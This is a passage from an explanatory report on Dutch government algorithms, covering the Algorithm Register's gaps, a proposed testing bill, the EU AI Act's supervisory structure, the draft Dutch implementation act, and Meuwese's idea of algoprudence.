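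The judgment weakens Dutch authorities' defence that their algorithms merely prepare a decision. If officials nearly always follow a risk score, Article 22 may apply even though a human signs the letter. The article criticised the government for failing to regulate profiling properly, and MPs then put questions to three members of the government. Most of Meuwese's work on algorithms is not known to have drawn as much political response.

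The study also produced a roadmap for authorities, with steps for everyone from lawyers to communication advisers, which stresses that providing clear information about algorithms is a legal duty. The third product, a plain-language document for citizens, explains how to request access to their data and which signs may indicate that an authority has used an algorithm. It is useful, but far more modest than the 2023 proposal. The personal environment would have shown citizens that an algorithm was involved, whereas they still have to work that out for themselves with this document.

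### The register in 2026

In spring 2026 the Algorithm Register held 1,424 entries, more than eleven times as many as when Meuwese gave her lecture. Each entry now has a category, such as "impactful", and shows whether the algorithm is in use and which impact assessment the public body has done. For example, the health inspectorate has an entry for a decision tree that helps it decide which new care providers need attention first. The entry uses fairly ordinary words, so a care provider might find it without knowing the system's name, NiZo. That is some improvement on what Meuwese described, but the provider still cannot learn from the entry how the algorithm ranked them.

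The quality of the entries is a bigger problem. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports on two studies by the central government's audit service. In one, auditors checked 37 entries from ten organisations. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, but the field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and the field for weighing pros and cons listed almost only pros. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, a particular concern for municipalities, which buy much of their software.

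The other study looked at how eight organisations used the government's guidance on algorithms. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. This may be the most discouraging finding for Meuwese's proposal, since an authority cannot report how well its algorithm performs if it does not measure whether it works.

Registration remains voluntary, as Verboeket and Van den Brink confirm, and the Court of Audit found in 2024 that many of the government's AI systems were missing from the register. By mid-August 2025, ministries had identified 357 algorithms, of which about 273 were in the register. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that only 13 of the 357 were high-risk AI systems. Another 247 were "impactful", meaning for instance that they directly affect citizens, and the ministries published the other 97 for various reasons. The government could therefore have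 achieved its 2025 aim for the ministries by registering only the 13 high-risk systems, and the AI Act's registration duty would not cover most of the rest. Some ministries went further. The Ministry of Economic Affairs told the Tweede Kamer that it wanted all its impactful algorithms in the register by March 2026.

A voluntary register can be incomplete. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the benefits office at the centre of the childcare scandal was using an unregistered algorithm. Since 2022 the office has used it to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare allowance, so that it can offer them personal help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. But the Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that colleagues who look for benefit abuse could read the notes of the conversations with these parents.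 The case is a good example of Meuwese's question about where service ends and enforcement begins.

The government still has a reasonable defence of the register. Van Huffelen told the MPs in 2023 that she had not wanted to wait until everything was perfect, and that the register was one of several measures, along with the supervisor and the AI Act. An entry at least reveals that an algorithm exists. In 2025 the state secretary for justice, Struycken, called publication an essential part of protecting citizens' rights, and the government told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that local authorities were working hard on their entries too.

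Registration can also benefit the authority itself. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), staff of the consumer authority ACM say that it forced them to ask what counts as an algorithm and whether theirs were up to standard, which is a small version of the self-examination Meuwese wanted. A plain list may also be more useful to journalists, MPs and the DCA, who can compare methods across authorities, than to citizens. Meuwese deliberately confined her lecture to citizens and researchers, so her criticism does not settle whether the register is worthwhile for others. In mid-2023 the register had only about 400 visitors a week, which suggests that few ordinary people were using it.

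### A bill that would require test results

In *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, the MPs Six Dijkstra (NSC) and Kathmann (Labour) propose compulsory scientific tests for algorithms that authorities use for risk profiling. This proposal is the closest thing to a legal version of Meuwese's performance reports. After talking to AP staff, the MPs decided to include algorithms that only prepare a selection, because the preparation can itself be decisive. Meuwese had made much the same point about decisions.

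Under the bill, an authority would normally check a random sample of people alongside those whom the algorithm selects. It would then compare how many violations each method finds, test whether the chosen characteristics are statistically linked to violations, and measure whether the selection falls more heavily on legally protected groups. The authority would publish the results in the Algorithm Register, together with its reasons for considering the method proportionate, and mention the results in letters to citizens. In the DUO example, the student would not have had a personal page, but she would have learned from the letter about both the high hit rate and the unequal selection, without first having to suspect that an algorithm was involved.

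The memorandum cites a 2024 article by Meuwese, J. Parie and A. Voogt on algoprudence, the idea of building shared norms through published judgments on particular algorithms. The citation does not show that she supports the bill. The MPs consider machine learning by definition unsuitable for enforcement, while the article's title refers to its responsible use. In 2021, Meuwese was also sceptical of a flat ban on "black box" algorithms.

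Six Dijkstra and Kathmann also write that the bill can only work if the law appoints a supervisor who checks the tests and can impose a fine or order an authority to act. The two MPs have put their draft out for public consultation, but it is not known to have gone any further.

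## Supervision under the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act requires national supervisors that can investigate AI systems, order changes and impose fines, powers the DCA never had. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for riskier systems. It applies directly throughout the EU, but each member state has to choose its own supervisors, which the Netherlands did late.

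### Brussels overtakes The Hague

In January 2022, a month after the coalition had promised an algorithm supervisor, Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2022) wrote in *Een Wet op de Artificiële Intelligentie* that the European legislator was overtaking the national one. The Commission's proposed AI Act contained binding rules for AI in every sector, while the Dutch government had non-binding guidelines on algorithms. The government had considered turning these guidelines into law, but now seemed to want to see first how they related to the Commission's proposal. Meuwese and Wolswinkel expected the proposal to survive largely intact and advised the Dutch legislator to follow the negotiations closely.

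The Commission borrowed the Act's method from EU product safety law. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must establish that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider usually does this check itself. The requirements are broad, so providers can rely on technical standards from European standards bodies. If a system follows those standards, the law presumes that it complies.

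Meuwese and Wolswinkel reported a recurring criticism that this leaves too much responsibility with providers. The criticism also applies to government, because a public authority that develops a system for its own use is also a provider and would be the first to judge its own work.

### What the Act asks of a national supervisor

The final Act kept this method. Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority, a term from product law for a body that checks products on the market. It must also designate a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test certain products containing AI, such as toys and lifts. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

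In 2024 Meuwese and Wolswinkel surveyed the final text of the Act. They explained that a market surveillance authority with good reason to think a system poses a risk can test it against all the Act's requirements. If the system falls short, the authority must order the organisation responsible to correct it within a set period. Anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the rules can complain to the authority.

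The DCA can only monitor, report and coordinate, but its remit includes more kinds of algorithms than the Act covers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI algoritmerisicos Nederland najaar 2023* (2023) covers everything from a single simple algorithm to a neural network, while the Act covers only AI systems, which excludes software that merely follows rules written by people.

Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought that many people overlooked this limit. They cited, among others, the Dutch MEP Van Sparrentak, who had said the technology that made the benefits scandal possible was now banned. If a municipality treats people unfairly with a points system that its staff drew up by hand, a supervisor can do nothing about it under the AI Act. This is a serious gap in the Netherlands, where ministries class very few of their algorithms as high-risk AI.

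Risk profiling also falls outside the Act's strictest rule, which bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a criminal offence solely on the basis of profiling or personality traits. The European Parliament tried and failed to extend the ban to administrative offences, which could have covered some checks on benefits.

Another exception in the Act frees a system in a high-risk area, such as access to public benefits, from most of the requirements if it does not substantially influence the outcome of a decision. Systems that profile people do not qualify. For AI that gives benefit claimants a risk score, the exception therefore does not reopen the gap that worried Meuwese in 2022, even if an authority argues that the system only prepares decisions.

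### Why the pyramid no longer fits

People often drew the Commission's proposal as a pyramid. A few banned uses were at the top, followed by high-risk systems, then systems such as chatbots that only had to be recognisable as AI, and then everything else. In 2022 Meuwese and Wolswinkel predicted that the pyramid would survive. Two years later they noted that they had been right, but concluded that the Act had become more complex than a pyramid.

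After ChatGPT arrived, EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which Meuwese and Wolswinkel compared to a sauce poured over the Act's whole pyramid of risk categories. Several chapters can now apply to one system, for instance when a company builds a high-risk application on a general-purpose model, and only the bans still form a clearly separate category.

A municipality that substantially changes a high-risk system it has bought becomes the system's provider and takes over the provider's duties. A supervisor will therefore often have to find out who changed what before it can decide who is responsible.

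The legislator also added duties for organisations that use AI, not only for those that sell it. Public authorities must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before using it, and people can ask for an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision about them. Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought that the rights to complain and to receive an explanation fitted the GDPR's approach better than that of product safety, whose limits were becoming clear.

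This partly answers the question Meuwese left open in May 2022 about which regulatory model suits algorithms. The EU chose product safety partly because it had no specific legal basis for regulating AI and had to rely on its power over the internal market. It then added individual rights to a model not designed for them. The supervisor therefore needs both the technical skills of a product inspector and experience with citizens' complaints.

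The AP seemed to Meuwese and Wolswinkel to have the best credentials for the role in the Netherlands, because it already presented itself as the coordinating supervisor of algorithms and AI. This was more a forecast than a recommendation. They also expected other regulators to keep a role, especially for products those regulators already inspected. During the negotiations, the Netherlands had pressed for the text to refer to market surveillance authorities in the plural.

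They saw less room for the national legislator to shape the content of the rules, since much of the real harmonisation would take place in the standards bodies. A country can encourage its supervisors to take part in that work, and can impose extra duties on organisations that use high-risk systems if those duties are compatible with EU law.

### The Dutch plan

In June 2024 the AP and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, called for supervision of AI to be arranged quickly. They delivered their final advice that November, after consulting the other regulators involved. The Dutch government adopted most of it, according to Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), a letter sent to the lower house on 20 April. But the government took almost a year and a half to turn the advice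 into a draft implementation act, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, which it put out for a six-week public consultation.

Meuwese wrote a seven-page article about the draft in *RegelMaat*, a journal on legislation of which she is an editor. Leiden University lists it as *Het conceptvoorstel voor een Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening in consultatie* (2026). The title doesn't indicate her opinion of the draft, so the assessment that follows is not attributed to her.

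The government proposes ten market surveillance authorities. Organisations that already deal with a regulator would keep the same one for AI. For example, the health inspectorate would supervise AI in medical devices, and the financial markets authority and the central bank would supervise it at financial institutions. The courts would have separate supervisors from within the judiciary, to protect their independence.

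The AP would get most of what is left. It would supervise nearly all the bans, most of the transparency rules and most of the high-risk areas, including education, employment, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. It would clearly be the main supervisor for government algorithms. The Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat gives two reasons: the AP has experience across sectors, and dividing these areas among other regulators would require each to build its own AI expertise.

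The AP and the RDI would jointly coordinate the ten authorities, with the RDI as the central point of contact. Formally, the draft gives the RDI's role to the Minister of Economic Affairs. All the authorities would have to agree on a protocol for working together and interpreting the Act's terms consistently. But the draft does not allow the coordinators to overrule another authority, so they would depend on persuasion, as the DCA does.

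The draft stays close to what the EU requires. Conventus Law reports that the government aimed for "pure and low-burden" implementation and did not use the limited room for additional national requirements. This makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several countries, but it also means the draft does not cover simple algorithms that fall outside the Act.

### Powers and independence

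Every authority except the two supervisors of the courts could order an organisation to correct a system and impose fines up to the Act's maximum. For banned practices, the maximum is 35 million euros or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Inspectors could use a false identity to gain access to an AI system, for instance to see how it treats an ordinary customer. They could enter a home without the resident's consent only if an examining magistrate gave permission.

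The draft would also allow fines for failing to assess the effects on fundamental rights or to give someone the explanation they are entitled to. Its article on fines makes no exception for public bodies. A supervisor with these powers would be much closer to the one Van Baarle wanted in 2023.

The draft's rules on the AP's independence are unusual. One member of the AP's board, who cannot be its chair, would be responsible for the AI Act, and the AP could take no decision under the Act without that member's vote. The AP would also have to separate staff working on the Act from staff working on its other tasks, except in support services. The government wants neither kind of supervision to be subordinate to the other.

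Separating AI Act supervision from privacy supervision would stop the AP from treating the AI Act as an appendix to privacy law. But many risk-profiling systems raise questions under both laws. Investigating one would require staff from both sides, and a strict separation could make that harder to arrange.

The AP would also be less independent of the government than it is under the GDPR. The Minister of Economic Affairs could adopt policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on innovation and on cooperation with other regulators, but not the chapter on investigations and fines. The minister could also adopt further rules on the information the AP must provide. Both powers would apply to the AP's work on public benefits, but not to its supervision of high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration and democratic processes, where the Act requires particular independence.

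Money may be a bigger constraint. In April 2026 the future supervisors were still working out what their new tasks would cost, and the government left open whether they would get extra funds or have to shift existing ones. The AP, which has the largest share of the work, faces a budget cut in 2027.

### Duties without a supervisor

The Act's duties take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package to simplify EU digital law.

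The text of the resulting amendment, *digitale omnibus inzake AI* (Europees Parlement en de Raad, 2026), dates from 18 June 2026. A guide by Agent Liability (2026), written before the amendment was adopted, lists 2 December 2027 as the proposed new date for high-risk uses in areas such as education and public benefits, and 2 August 2026 as the unchanged date for the transparency duties.

After the consultation, the government still had to revise the Dutch bill, ask the Council of State for advice and secure full funding before submitting it to parliament. As of December 2026, the bill is not known to have reached the lower house. Until the law takes effect, the Dutch authorities formally have neither the task nor the powers to enforce the Act, even though organisations must already comply with the parts that apply.

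The government knowingly accepted this delay to design the supervision carefully. Postponing the high-risk rules makes the delay less harmful, because fewer duties go without a supervisor. But it does not help with the bans, which have applied for almost two years. The AP can still act under the GDPR if a banned system processes personal data unlawfully.

### Algoprudence

Even with every power in the draft, a supervisor would still have to decide what counts as a responsible algorithm. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, argue that the law gives too little guidance on this. They examine risk profiling with machine learning, where software finds the risk criteria in data, against three principles of Dutch administrative law: an authority must give reasons for its decisions, prepare them carefully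 and act without bias.

All three principles are relevant, but none settles the practical choices. For instance, careful preparation requires a suitable method, but this requirement does not establish whether machine learning is suitable or which kind to use. Statistical patterns are also difficult to translate into the sort of reasons that lawyers expect.

Meuwese and colleagues thought the institutions that could make these principles concrete were making little progress. Courts depend on the few cases that reach them, and an administrative judge considers an algorithm only as part of a wider question about lawfulness. It is not the legislator's job to write very detailed rules. The supervisor had promised to explain the norms but had done little to explain them. Meuwese rarely criticises the supervisor this directly, although the same article lists the creation of the DCA among the important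 steps forward.

Their alternative is algoprudence, in which groups close to the practice judge particular algorithms and explain their reasoning. These judgments gradually build up shared norms, much as case law does. One of the first judgments concerned Rotterdam, which had recently stopped using machine learning to select welfare recipients for a re-examination of their benefits. A committee of experts convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, examined the case and published its advice with a statement of the problem.

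The selection would not have been neutral without machine learning either. In the traditional method, municipal officials draw up a profile by hand each year, such as single men with a housemate, and add random samples and people about whom they have received signals. Machine learning could be more effective and less arbitrary if the municipality documents and evaluates it properly, which is hard in practice. Even then, someone has to decide which characteristics to include, which type of algorithm to use and how to measure its fairness.

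Suppose a characteristic predicts mistakes in benefit claims well but also leads to more checks on one group of residents. A supervisor can rule on whether using it is lawful, but cannot choose between several lawful designs for the city. A committee can discuss that choice openly before anyone starts a legal procedure, and its reasoning may help other cities. The article discusses a similar system in Amsterdam, since discontinued, alongside Rotterdam's.

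The committees cannot demand documents, and a city can ignore their advice. If two committees disagree, no higher body decides between them. Meuwese and colleagues accept that algoprudence is neither binding nor hierarchical, and describe it as a continuing conversation. They insist that it should be more than a collection of best practices, because a committee has to argue why a particular choice is right. They also concede that the term may seem premature while the community of experts is still taking shape.

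Parie, Voogt and Meuwese disclose an interest in the idea. Parie and Voogt are on the board of Algorithm Audit, and Meuwese is on its advisory board. Their interest is a reason to want similar judgments from other organisations, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Algoprudence is probably most useful for authorities that want to do better but do not know how. It would have done little about the benefits office in the years when the office failed to see a problem, since such an office is unlikely to ask for a judgment or follow one. Dealing with it requires a supervisor that can investigate without the office's consent. A supervisor could use published judgments to work out what careful preparation requires, but it would have to justify any order or fine under the law itself.

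Meuwese is now studying a similar process for the AI Act. Since 1 January 2026 she and Francien Dechesne have led *The Artificial Intelligence Act in Action*, a project funded by the Dutch Research Council. According to Leiden University, it examines how different stakeholders interpret the Act's norms from the bottom up while there are no court rulings.
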